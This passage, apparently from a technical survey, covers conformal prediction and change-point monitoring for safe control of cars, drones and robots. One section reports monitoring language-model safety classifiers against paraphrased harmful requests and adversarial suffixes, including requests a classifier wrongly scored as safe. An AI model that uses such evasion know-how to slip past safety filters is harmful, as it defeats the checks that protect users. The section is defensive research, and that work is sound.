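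The quantile in step 3 is slightly higher than usual, so that coverage reaches 1 − α with probability 1 − δ over the recorded drives. With 1,000 drives, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the quantile is the 939th smallest score. For these values of α and δ, the formula works only with at least 150 drives.

Step 4 is a form of robust conformal prediction, with the size of the shift calculated from the change of policy. It relies on Lipschitz constants for how the car and the pedestrian move. Let x be the car's state, u its control input, y the pedestrian's state and T the number of steps. L_yx limits how much the pedestrian's next state changes per unit of change in the car's state, and the other constants follow the same pattern. Changing every input by at most Δu then moves the pedestrian by at most β_T Δu, where

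β_T = (L_yx A_T + L_yu)(1 + L_yy + … + L_yy^(T−1)),

A_T = L_xu (1 + L_xx + … + L_xx^(T−1)).

The score can't rise by more than the pedestrian moves, so a radius of q + β_T Δu is enough. But Δu depends on the next policy, which depends on the next radius. If the planned inputs change by at most L_U per metre of radius, and κ = β_T L_U, it is sufficient that

r_next ≥ q + κ |r_next − r|.

The smallest solution is

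r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r_next = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

For the weak interaction in the traffic example, κ is 0.25. If the car starts with a margin of 1 m, the error quantile is 0.58 m, and the rule gives (0.58 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.66 m. The next margins are 0.53, 0.48 and 0.45 m, and each is large enough for the traffic that results from using it. For the strong interaction, κ is 1.2 and the first error quantile is 1.53 m. The inequality then has no solution, because every metre added to the margin adds 1.2 m to the requirement.

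Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that for κ below 1/3, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of the correct value, where C bounds the error in estimating the quantile. With exact quantiles, the rule converges for any κ below 1. In that case, a radius that is too large shrinks towards the correct value without passing it, and one that is too small overshoots only once. The stricter limit of 1/3 allows for sampling errors, which can repeatedly push the radius below the correct value.

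### Simulated pedestrians and quadcopters

In the first simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it. By design, the predictor did not model this reaction. Each episode had 1,000 drives and a 90% coverage target. The radius started large and shrank to about 0.78 m, and coverage never fell below the target.

When the car recalibrated without adding a margin for the next policy, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had settled. This probably happened because a car with a large radius keeps its distance, so the pedestrian walks almost as predicted and the scores are small. Small scores lead to a smaller radius, so the next policy passes much closer and the pedestrian steps further aside. Two rules that calibrated a single time settled on radii of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell to near zero. These misses were less dangerous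 than the low coverage suggests, because the simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car.

In the second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 flights per episode. The starting radius was 8 m and κ was 0.6. The first quantile was about 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1.02 m. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal than with any other rule. The radius settled even though κ was above 1/3.

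No collisions occurred under any of the rules tested, including those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether the added distance prevents accidents, though it does show that the method can reduce an overly large radius.

### The safe start and the known constants

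The method assumes that the engineer knows a safe starting radius, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any permitted policy. Choosing such a radius is harder on a street than in open air. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 7.5 m in five seconds, and a radius that allows for every possible path may leave the car no way through. The guarantee also requires the planner to find a plan.

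The Lipschitz constants are a bigger problem, because β_T can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a β_T of at least 190 over five seconds, even counting only positions at least 0.8 m from the car. By this bound, changing the car's velocity by 0.1 m/s could move the pedestrian by 19 m. The pedestrian's reaction never exceeds 1 m/s, so the real change can't be more than 10 m.

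Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too loose even for moderately long plans. They suggest estimating the constants from the largest changes observed across a grid of radii, though this lowers the confidence somewhat. This is easy in a simulator, but on a road the car would have to use small radii to measure how pedestrians react, before anyone knew those radii were safe.

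A finite L_U may not exist either. The proof that one exists covers convex planning problems with a single best plan, but avoiding an obstacle is not a convex problem. A slightly larger radius can make the best plan jump from passing on the right to passing on the left. A slower version of the method searches for the next radius directly and doesn't need L_U, but it still needs β_T.

Even with correct constants, the bound covers only changes caused by the car's own policy. If the road freezes between two episodes, the old scores no longer apply. The confidence level also applies to each episode separately, not to the whole series. With δ = 5%, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 100% after 20 episodes, so a long series of updates needs a much smaller δ and more data.

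*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the same kind of sensitivity bound to teams of robots, with a separate margin for each class, such as ground robots and drones. Robots on one mission influence each other, so the method gives each class a single score per mission. The score can allow a set number of failures, for example one robot in five losing track of a target. The paper's exact binomial calculation requires 29 missions for α = 10% and δ = 5%, compared with 150 drives for the formula above. The method still requires a bound on how strongly each class's scores respond to a change in the margins.

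### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function like the one Zhou and colleagues used, the controller picks the permitted action closest to the one it would otherwise take. In June 2026, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues applied their update rule to such controllers, and to related ones that keep a system stable, in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. Here the margin allows for errors in the model of the machine's dynamics, and each run's score is the largest model error during that run. The circularity arises even without pedestrians, because a new margin leads to new actions, which can take the machine to states where the model is less accurate.

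In one example, a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. A state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model assumes that x changes at the rate u, the control input, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so x moves in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. The calibration runs use a constant input of −0.3 for two seconds. The state rises, so every run is safe, and the 90% quantile of the model error is 1.34.

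With this margin, the controller applies an input of 1.34 − 0.5x, which according to the model moves the state away from the boundary. In reality it pushes the state towards the boundary. In every run, the model error exceeds 1.34 and the state becomes unsafe within 1.2 seconds. The calibration runs showed no sign of the danger, though a model with the wrong sign is an extreme case.

The extension's guarantee begins with the first updated policy, so it doesn't require a safe starting margin. The initial runs have no guarantee and should be done in a simulator or on a test track. The bound on the change in model error again grows exponentially with the length of the run.

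In one test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles that disturbed its motion when it came close. Each of 20 episodes had 200 calibration runs, and κ was 0.3. The table gives results for the last episode, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Margin | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | – | 26% |
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 67% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, nothing added | 2.34 | 87% | 100% |
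| Iterative update | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

The three margins differ by only 6%, yet coverage ranges from 67% to almost 100%. The smallest margin was enough to prevent every collision, so the experiment supports the coverage guarantee but doesn't show a gain in safety. On a simulated pendulum, calibrating once gave 98% coverage and stabilised every run, so the policy change had little effect there.

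Large safety margins can cause the model errors they are meant to guard against. When a quadcopter tried to fly between columns, large margins blocked its path and made it brake sharply, which is when the model was least accurate. The quadcopter got stuck with the margin of 0.67 from a single calibration, but passed through safely after the iterative update reduced the margin further.

### Limiting the departure from a trusted policy

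In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) avoid Lipschitz constants for the environment by limiting how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one. Both policies must choose actions at random with known probabilities. The limited policy gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of its probability under the new policy and β times its probability under the trusted policy. The table shows an example for a car with β = 2.

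| Action | Trusted policy | New policy | Limited policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Hold speed | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Accelerate | 10% | 50% | 29% |

The limited policy matches the trusted policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is very large. To choose β, the method uses losses recorded under the trusted policy, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. It weights each loss by the ratio of the action's probability under the limited policy to its probability under the trusted policy. In this example, a violation after accelerating gets a weight of about 2.9, and one after braking gets 0.29. As in weighted conformal prediction, the method also adds a worst-case loss for the next, unknown case. It raises β from a value near zero and stops before the weighted average loss exceeds the permitted risk α. Picking the most aggressive policy that looks safe would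 instead favour policies whose risk happened to look too low in the data.

If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced by another. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 5%, the limit is 14.5%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several updates, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

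The method was tested on choosing training data for regression models and on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules. In the regression task, violations stayed at the 20% target. In the sequence task, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were infeasible without the limit. Moderate limits reduced that share and slightly improved the best designs, probably because fewer trials were wasted on infeasible sequences. Neither task involved controlling a moving machine.

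These assumptions may not hold for a car. The trusted policy must already meet the risk target, and the same action in the same situation must stay as risky as before, which isn't true once the road freezes. The mix of situations must also stay the same, but a car that accelerates more will be close to other cars more often. An engineer could avoid this problem by treating a whole drive as one action, but the probability ratios would then multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the trusted one to take each of ten actions, that drive gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such drives may dominate the estimate. An ordinary model predictive controller, which always returns the same action in the same state, would first need some randomness in its choices.

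## Detecting that calibration has been lost

Online recalibration adjusts the intervals but does not determine whether the road has changed. Restarting calibration or handing over to a fallback controller requires an explicit alarm. A monitor is a rule that uses the data to decide when to raise this alarm, and the detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm. A good monitor has a short delay and few false alarms, but reducing one usually increases the other.

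### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Kupiec's test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when an engineer applies it once to a sample of fixed size. If a car applied it to every separate block of 100 seconds on a dry road, the chance of at least one false alarm within an hour would be 84%. Retesting all the accumulated data every second is worse, because a false alarm is then certain eventually. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) makes the same point about engineers who check calibration daily at the 5% level.

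A simple fix is to divide the 5% among the tests. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten tests at the 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%, and ten tests at 0.5% each brought it down to 3%. The rate ends up below 5% because the division doesn't account for successive tests sharing most of their data. The engineer also has to know the number of tests in advance, or give each later test a smaller share. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried shrinking shares in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) and got looser bounds at every sample size than with a method designed for continuous monitoring.

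### CUSUM on misses

The best-known method of this kind is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. It adds up evidence for a change and discards the total whenever the evidence points the other way. On the dry road 10% of the car's ±0.33 m intervals miss, and on ice 41% do. After each outcome the sum changes by the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome is on ice:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + g(t)),

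where g(t) = ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41 after a miss and ln(0.59/0.90) = −0.42 after a covered outcome. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

Without the floor at zero, the sum would fall by an average of 0.24 per second on a dry road, reaching about −860 after an hour. The car would then need more than 40 minutes on ice to bring the sum back to zero. With the floor, five misses in a row are enough for an alarm at h = 6.9.

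That threshold comes from a bound in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), which puts the average time between false alarms at eʰ steps or more. Setting h = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 is enough for an average of at least 1,000 seconds. The bound is conservative, and the car's real average would be several thousand seconds.

On ice the sum rises by

0.41 × 1.41 − 0.59 × 0.42 ≈ 0.33

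per second on average, so it reaches the threshold after about 6.9/0.33 ≈ 21 seconds. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution of misses from the old one.

A monitor that counts misses treats an error of 0.34 m the same as one of 0.9 m. If the monitor uses the error x itself, the same logarithm becomes 9.4x² − 0.69, with x in metres. A 0.34 m error then adds only 0.4, while one just above 0.9 m raises the alarm on its own. The average rise on ice is 0.81 per second, which is the divergence between the two Gaussians, and the delay falls to about 9 seconds. The table gives the delay for longer times between false alarms.

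| Average time between false alarms, at least | Threshold | Delay, counting misses | Delay, using error sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 6.9 | 21 s | 9 s |
| One day | 11.4 | 35 s | 14 s |
| One year | 17.3 | 52 s | 21 s |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. A monitor that uses error sizes can therefore be set for a year between false alarms and have the same delay as one that counts misses and is set for 17 minutes. These delays are approximate; a strict upper bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives 29 and 16 seconds for the first row.

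No other monitor can do much better. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains that an average of γ steps between false alarms requires ln γ units of evidence, and each new observation supplies only as many units as the divergence. Lorden proved this limit for large γ in 1971. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits Moustakides (1986) with proving that CUSUM has exactly the shortest worst-case delay when both distributions are known.

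Engineers seldom know the new distribution in advance. The car's monitor is tuned to a miss rate of 41%, and its sum tends to fall whenever the real rate is below 23%. If rain only doubles the rate to 20%, the alarm may therefore take minutes. Even a monitor tuned to 20% would take about 156 seconds, because each observation gives little evidence of a small change.

The monitor also has to check an interval that does not adapt. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 brings coverage on ice back to 80% in about nine seconds. A CUSUM on its misses then tends to fall, usually before it has reached the threshold. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) describes the same effect in monitors that adjust their own alarm threshold. The adjustment that holds the alarm rate constant also masks slow change, whatever its cause. A car can avoid this by planning with the adaptive interval and monitoring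 with the fixed dry-road interval.

### Betting against exchangeability

CUSUM needs a model of the errors before and after the change. Conformal test martingales, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, need neither. They test exchangeability by betting against it:

1. Rank each new score among all the scores so far. The conformal p-value is the share of scores that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. An unusually large error has a p-value near 0.
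2. Before seeing the next p-value, choose a betting function on the range from 0 to 1 whose average is 1.
3. Multiply the current wealth, which starts at 1, by the function's value at the new p-value.

If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A process with this property is called a martingale. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches c:

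Pr(wealth ≥ c at any time) ≤ 1/c.

A car that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it drives.

A simple bet on large errors multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.02 increases it by 48% and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%. On ice, with p-values based on dry-road errors, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.15 per second. If betting starts when the ice begins, the wealth reaches 100 after about 32 seconds.

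If the martingale has already run for an hour on a dry road, however, its wealth has typically shrunk to about 10⁻⁷¹, and recovery takes at least 19 minutes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that this delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, and that mixing several betting functions does not always prevent it. Their remedy is to start a new martingale at every step and take a weighted sum of them all. If the weight for the martingale started at step k shrinks slightly faster than 1/k, the car's delay after a dry hour drops to less than two minutes, even with the same simple bet. In one of their simulations, restarting made detection about 350 times faster for the latest change.

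Ranking causes a further problem, which *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls test-time contamination. Scores from the new regime join the scores used for comparison, so later scores look increasingly ordinary and the wealth can start to fall. If the car starts on ice and has no earlier scores, the test has nothing to detect, because the icy errors are exchangeable with each other.

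*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that exchangeability is also the wrong property to test when successive observations depend on each other. The scores may then fail the test even though the regime has not changed. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) addresses this problem for a robot whose 500 consecutive estimates share most of their information. Its test bets directly on whether each interval will cover its outcome. The bet is fair as long as the chance of coverage, given everything observed so far, equals the nominal level.

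For the car, such a bet could multiply the wealth by 4.1 after a miss and by 0.66 after a covered outcome, so the expected factor is 1 when the chance of a miss is 10%. The logarithms of these factors are 1.41 and −0.42, the same amounts that CUSUM adds after each outcome, so CUSUM is equivalent to this bet with the wealth reset to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

### Two promises about false alarms

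Without the reset, the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm has an upper limit, such as 1%. With the reset, the limit is instead a minimum average time between false alarms, and the monitor will certainly raise one if the car drives long enough. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain that any monitor with a finite average time between false alarms has a 100% chance of eventually raising one.

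A monitor can raise a false alarm well before its average time to false alarm. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential for common detectors. A monitor that averages 1,000 seconds to a false alarm therefore has about a 10% chance of raising one in the first 100 seconds.

Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is suitable when an alarm would ground an aircraft or recall a fleet. The drawback is that the detection delay has to grow with the time before the change, though only logarithmically for the best methods. When an alarm only makes a car slow down briefly, occasional false alarms are tolerable, and the average time between them is a more useful measure.

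### Harmful and harmless changes

A driver doesn't need an alarm when the ice melts, although the error distribution has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor a chosen risk, such as the miss rate, and ignore changes that don't raise it by more than a tolerance. Their method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk from held-out data and a lower confidence bound on the risk during operation, which it updates after each outcome. It raises an alarm when

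lower bound on the current risk > upper bound on the old risk + tolerance.

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, so the engineer can check it every second. If each bound has at most a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas calibrated prediction sets for images to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, and tolerated a rise of 5 percentage points in the miss rate. They then added fog at three levels of severity. Only the densest fog consistently reduced coverage enough to trigger an alarm. In other simulations, conformal test martingales responded similarly to slow harmless and slow harmful drifts, and often detected neither.

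When the distribution drifts, the guarantee covers the average risk since monitoring began, which responds slowly to a late change. If the car drives on a dry road for an hour and then reaches ice, its overall miss rate takes more than 11 minutes to pass 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a separate test at every step, which keeps earlier data from masking the change. However, this guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms instead of limiting the probability of ever raising one.

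*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes by whether reweighting old errors can correct for them. The method runs two martingales. The first uses only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the method starts to weight the old scores, as in weighted conformal prediction. The second bets on the p-values from these weighted scores, so it should grow only if the reweighting fails.

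| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The inputs changed, and reweighting corrects for it |
| Large | Large | The inputs are too far from the old data |
| Small | Large | Outcomes depend on the inputs in a new way |

A car that moves from town to the motorway would ideally be in the first row. A car on ice would be in the third row if it had no road thermometer. If it had a thermometer but no earlier error data from freezing roads, it would probably be in the second row.

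In medical spending data, the inputs shifted but coverage stayed above 90%. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. To measure detection speed, Prinster and colleagues changed how outcomes depended on inputs in three datasets, limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Their average delays were 116, 190 and 173 steps, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. When they instead allowed one false alarm every 20,000 steps on average, the gap nearly vanished on two of the datasets. Unweighted martingales were as fast as weighted ones, so the weights prevent unnecessary alarms but don't speed up detection.

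A change that reweighting cannot correct may still be harmless. The martingales can also grow when errors are unusually small, so a drying road could raise an alarm and be classified as a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. The main theorem also requires that each new observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones, a condition that Prinster and colleagues added in a correction after finding a counterexample with three observations. The successive errors of a moving machine often violate this condition.

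### Monitors that see only inputs

A monitor that uses outcomes has to wait for them. The wait is only one second in the car's case, but *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that in many other applications outcomes are usually unavailable when the monitor has to decide, so it can use only the inputs.

An input monitor can warn before the first bad prediction. But it can't detect ice without a road thermometer, and it may raise an alarm when the car enters a motorway even if the prediction intervals are still correct there. The spread of an ensemble has the same limitation because it also depends only on the inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to estimate the errors that can't be measured without labels. This works when the new errors resemble old ones with similar inputs, but a model trained on dry roads will predict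 dry-road errors on ice.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) adds that a single monitor on the inputs can't distinguish between underlying problems, and uses several monitors on different features. A car could likewise monitor its inputs for an early warning and its one-second errors for confirmation.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor on four classifiers that flag harmful requests to language models. The monitor uses classifier scores rather than outcomes, comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 simulated streams that contained no change.

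Each test stream had 500 harmless requests followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to trick a model. Leong ran 800 combinations of classifier, type of change, window length and random seed. The monitor passed if it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a paired stream with no change, which it did in 86.8% of the combinations. The average delay was 39.7 requests with the shorter window. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so all the failures were early or false alarms.

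The delay depended on the combination of classifier and change. For paraphrased requests, it averaged 28 steps with the classifier DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma. For requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to fool a classifier, the delay was longer with DeBERTa, at 37 steps, than with ShieldGemma, at 28. A threshold that suits one classifier may therefore be a poor choice for another.

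When Leong made the harmless requests realistically varied by mixing five sources, including computer code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed requests lowered it to 2.6%. A car manufacturer that sets a threshold on test-track data should likewise expect more false alarms on public roads.

These detection rates are weak evidence that the monitors can detect lost accuracy, because the earlier requests were harmless and the later ones mostly harmful, so even a working classifier's scores should change. A harder test used 22 requests that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's own scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the new scores looked like those of harmless requests. The monitor on another classifier, Llama Guard, detected the change in 14 of 40 runs.

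Leong also tried to repair the classifiers' prediction sets after an alarm by reweighting old cases. For three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the weights separated old cases from new ones perfectly, so every old case received the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. The effective sample size stayed at its maximum of 300, which an engineer could easily mistake for a good sign. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage on one type of change from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. Since the old cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, even exact input-based weights would not have guaranteed coverage.

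### After the alarm

An alarm shows that a change has probably happened, but not when. The car needs the time of the change to decide which errors to keep for recalibration. With CUSUM, a natural estimate is the last time the sum was zero, but this estimate comes with no measure of its possible error.

*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) constructs a confidence set of possible change times after an alarm from any detector. The set contains every time t up to the alarm that a test doesn't reject as the change time. When the distributions before and after the change are known, the test rejects t if some stretch of data ending just before t looks too much like the new regime, or if some stretch starting at t looks too much like the old one. For the car, a run of large errors just before t would be evidence that the ice began earlier.

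If the alarm is false, the change hasn't happened yet, so no set of past times can contain it. Saha and Ramdas prove that for detectors with a finite average time between false alarms, no set of times up to the alarm can contain the time of the change with a fixed probability such as 90%. They therefore guarantee 90% coverage only among cases in which the alarm came after the change. The set doesn't help the driver judge whether a given alarm is false.

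Their main method requires independent data and a known distribution before the change, but makes no assumption about the distribution afterwards. Earlier methods worked only with CUSUM and known distributions from certain families, and their guarantees held only for very late changes and very rare false alarms. Assuming that the old distribution is known is reasonable for a car with a long record on dry roads, but less so for a robot that has just entered service.

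Suppose the ice begins at second 1,000, the alarm comes at second 1,021, and the confidence set for the start of the ice runs from second 990 to 1,008. If the car keeps all errors since second 990, it has 32, but ten of them come from the dry road and make the new interval too narrow. If it keeps only those since second 1,008, it has 14, all from ice, which is enough for a finite 90% interval. The later start is safer when errors have grown, but it makes the interval noisier. Errors recorded just before an alarm also tend to be larger than usual for the new regime, because large errors trigger the alarm. An interval calibrated on them will tend to be too wide at first, and the car can correct this with errors recorded after the alarm.

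## Triggering a fallback controller

An alarm protects a car only if a safer controller can take over in time. Most systems with a fallback use the Simplex arrangement, which *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, credits to Sha and colleagues. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple controller verified in advance, and a switch between them. The simple controller can guarantee safety only from certain states, which make up its recoverable region. The switch hands control to the simple controller when the capable one proposes an action that could take the system out of this region within one time step.

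Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. From speed v with deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the recoverable region contains all states in which the nearest obstacle is further away than that. A car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road, where it can brake at 7 m/s², needs 29 m. On ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 200 m, so a switch that relied on the dry-road distance would hand over control 171 m too late.

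The basic arrangement therefore guards against mistakes by the capable controller, but not against a regime change that invalidates the recoverable region. Handling such a change also requires a calibration monitor whose alarm can trigger the switch, and a fallback that engineers have verified for the new regime.

### The timing condition

A handover prevents a violation if

detection delay + switching time + time the fallback needs < time to a violation.

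All these times start at the regime change, and the time to a violation assumes that the capable controller does nothing useful after that point. Suppose the car is closing on the car ahead at 1 m/s when it reaches the ice. The fallback brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs one second to match speeds, and switching takes 0.1 seconds. The table shows how large the gap must be when the car reaches the ice, using the average CUSUM delays from the previous section.

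| Monitor | Detection delay | Total time | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM that counts misses | 21 s | 22.1 s | 24.1 m |
| CUSUM that uses error sizes | 9 s | 10.1 s | 12.1 m |
| Road thermometer | 1 s | 2.1 s | 4.1 m |

These gaps are half a metre larger than necessary, because the closing speed falls while the fallback brakes. But the delays are averages, and a single delay can easily be twice as long.

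A car already at its limit, with a margin of 0.33 m, has a 21% risk of a violation in every second on ice. The chance of a violation within nine seconds is about 87%, so even the faster CUSUM usually triggers too late. The car can meet the timing condition only by keeping a larger gap beforehand or by using a sensor that responds to the ice itself.

Switching controllers is rarely the bottleneck. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) reports that, in a Simplex arrangement with several candidate controllers, the added calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds.

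How long a fallback controller needs depends on what it can sense. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) examines a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In one scenario, the fallback always returned the car to a lower level of risk within five time steps, but not always within four. When the pedestrian sensor failed a third or half of the time, the fallback could no longer guarantee this at all. For a car following another, the proofs of recovery succeeded only if the car ahead braked normally or the fallback drove more aggressively.

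### Switching on ensemble disagreement

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents SODA-MPC, which switches to a fallback controller when the members of an ensemble disagree. Ten small neural networks each predict a pedestrian's next position from the previous 14. Normally, an MPC keeps the car away from the average predicted path. A monitor measures the variance of the ten predictions in the direction where they differ most. If this variance exceeds a threshold, a second MPC takes over and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed of 4.5 m/s.

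The threshold comes from 100 recorded walks. Positions within one walk depend on each other, so Contreras and colleagues took the disagreement value at one random moment in each walk. They set the threshold at the 97th smallest of these 100 values. A new value from the same distribution exceeds the threshold with probability 4/101, or about 4%.

Each method ran in 20 simulations. In ten, the pedestrian crossed the road as in a recorded walk. In the other ten, the pedestrian followed the recorded walk for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car at top speed. SODA-MPC never hit the pedestrian, and it got past the ordinary pedestrian in six of ten runs, compared with seven for a controller that always relied on the ensemble. That controller hit the running pedestrian, as did one that added a conformal margin calibrated on ordinary walks. A controller that always used the fallback had no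 collisions but never reached its goal.

The monitor raised a false alarm in 12 of 270 checks of ordinary pedestrians (4.4%) and detected the change in 210 of 230 checks of running pedestrians (91.3%). The 20 misses all came in the first two checks after the change. There were ten runs, so the monitor must have missed both of these checks in every run and detected the change at every later one. The 91.3% therefore reflects the delay in detection, and it would have been higher if the runs had lasted longer.

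The car replanned about every 0.2 seconds, so the alarm came roughly half a second after the pedestrian started to run. At that moment the two were typically about 27 m apart and closing at up to 14.5 m/s, which left just under two seconds before a collision. SODA-MPC met the timing condition here, but might not have if the pedestrian had started running when the car was 10 m away.

### Why false alarms accumulate

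A false-alarm rate of 4% per check can lead to false alarms on most drives. With 27 independent checks per drive, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.96²⁷, or about 67%.

Contreras and colleagues also applied the monitor to Trajectron++, a large model that predicts the movements of many road users. They again calibrated for a 4% false-alarm rate at individual time steps, but counted a whole trajectory as abnormal if any step exceeded the threshold. The monitor flagged 869 of 6,230 ordinary trajectories (13.9%) and 211 of 230 abnormal ones. If false alarms were independent across time steps, just four steps would produce a 15% rate, so the false alarms probably clustered in a few unusual trajectories.

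An engineer who wants a false alarm rate of 4% per trajectory can calibrate the threshold on the largest disagreement in each recorded trajectory instead of the disagreement at a random moment. The threshold will be higher, so the monitor will react later to real changes.

The conformal guarantee limits only false alarms, because it depends on how much the networks disagree about ordinary pedestrians, the only kind in the calibration data. If a change does not affect how much the networks disagree, as was the case when the five braking networks were applied to towing the heavy trailer, alarms continue at the false-alarm rate of 4%. The detection rate of 91.3% therefore applies to only one kind of behaviour, and no theorem extends it to others.

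The fallback's safety also depends on the assumed top speed. A cyclist can exceed 4.5 m/s, and the car would then avoid too small an area.

### Keeping a recovery plan available

SODA-MPC looks for a cautious plan only after the alarm, when one may no longer exist. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that keeps the system out of any state from which it has no safe fallback. The controller is designed for machines that locate themselves with a camera and a neural network, and whose other sensors are too limited to do the same job.

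The engineer first chooses how large an error in the network's estimate the controller should tolerate. A larger tolerance makes normal operation more cautious, and a smaller one triggers the fallback more often. At every step, the controller then computes two plans that begin with the same action:

1. The normal plan pursues the task using the camera.
2. The fallback plan uses only the reliable sensors. It must reach a recovery region within a fixed number of steps, whatever the disturbances and tolerated errors turn out to be.

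A recovery region is a set of states in which a simple policy can keep the machine safe indefinitely without the camera. For a drone, this might mean sitting on the ground with its motors off. The normal plan and the fallback plan share their first action, so the machine can still carry out the rest of the fallback plan if an alarm comes at the next step.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road, where landing was forbidden. It slowed down on the near side and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Under another controller, which looked for a landing plan only after the camera had failed, the drone came down on the road.

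The monitor has to raise an alarm by the time the error first exceeds the tolerance. Sinha and colleagues calibrate it on recorded failures. Each recorded run that contains a failure contributes one anomaly score, taken at the moment the error first exceeds the tolerance. With 99 failures and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current score is above the fifth smallest of the 99. For |A| recorded failures, the probability of missing a new one is at most

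δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV,

where δ is the permitted miss rate and TV is the total-variation distance between the old and new failures, as measured at the moment they occur.

This guarantee limits missed failures but not false alarms, the opposite of the guarantee in SODA-MPC. However, the engineer needs examples of failure. With fewer than 19 examples at δ = 5%, the monitor will raise an alarm constantly.

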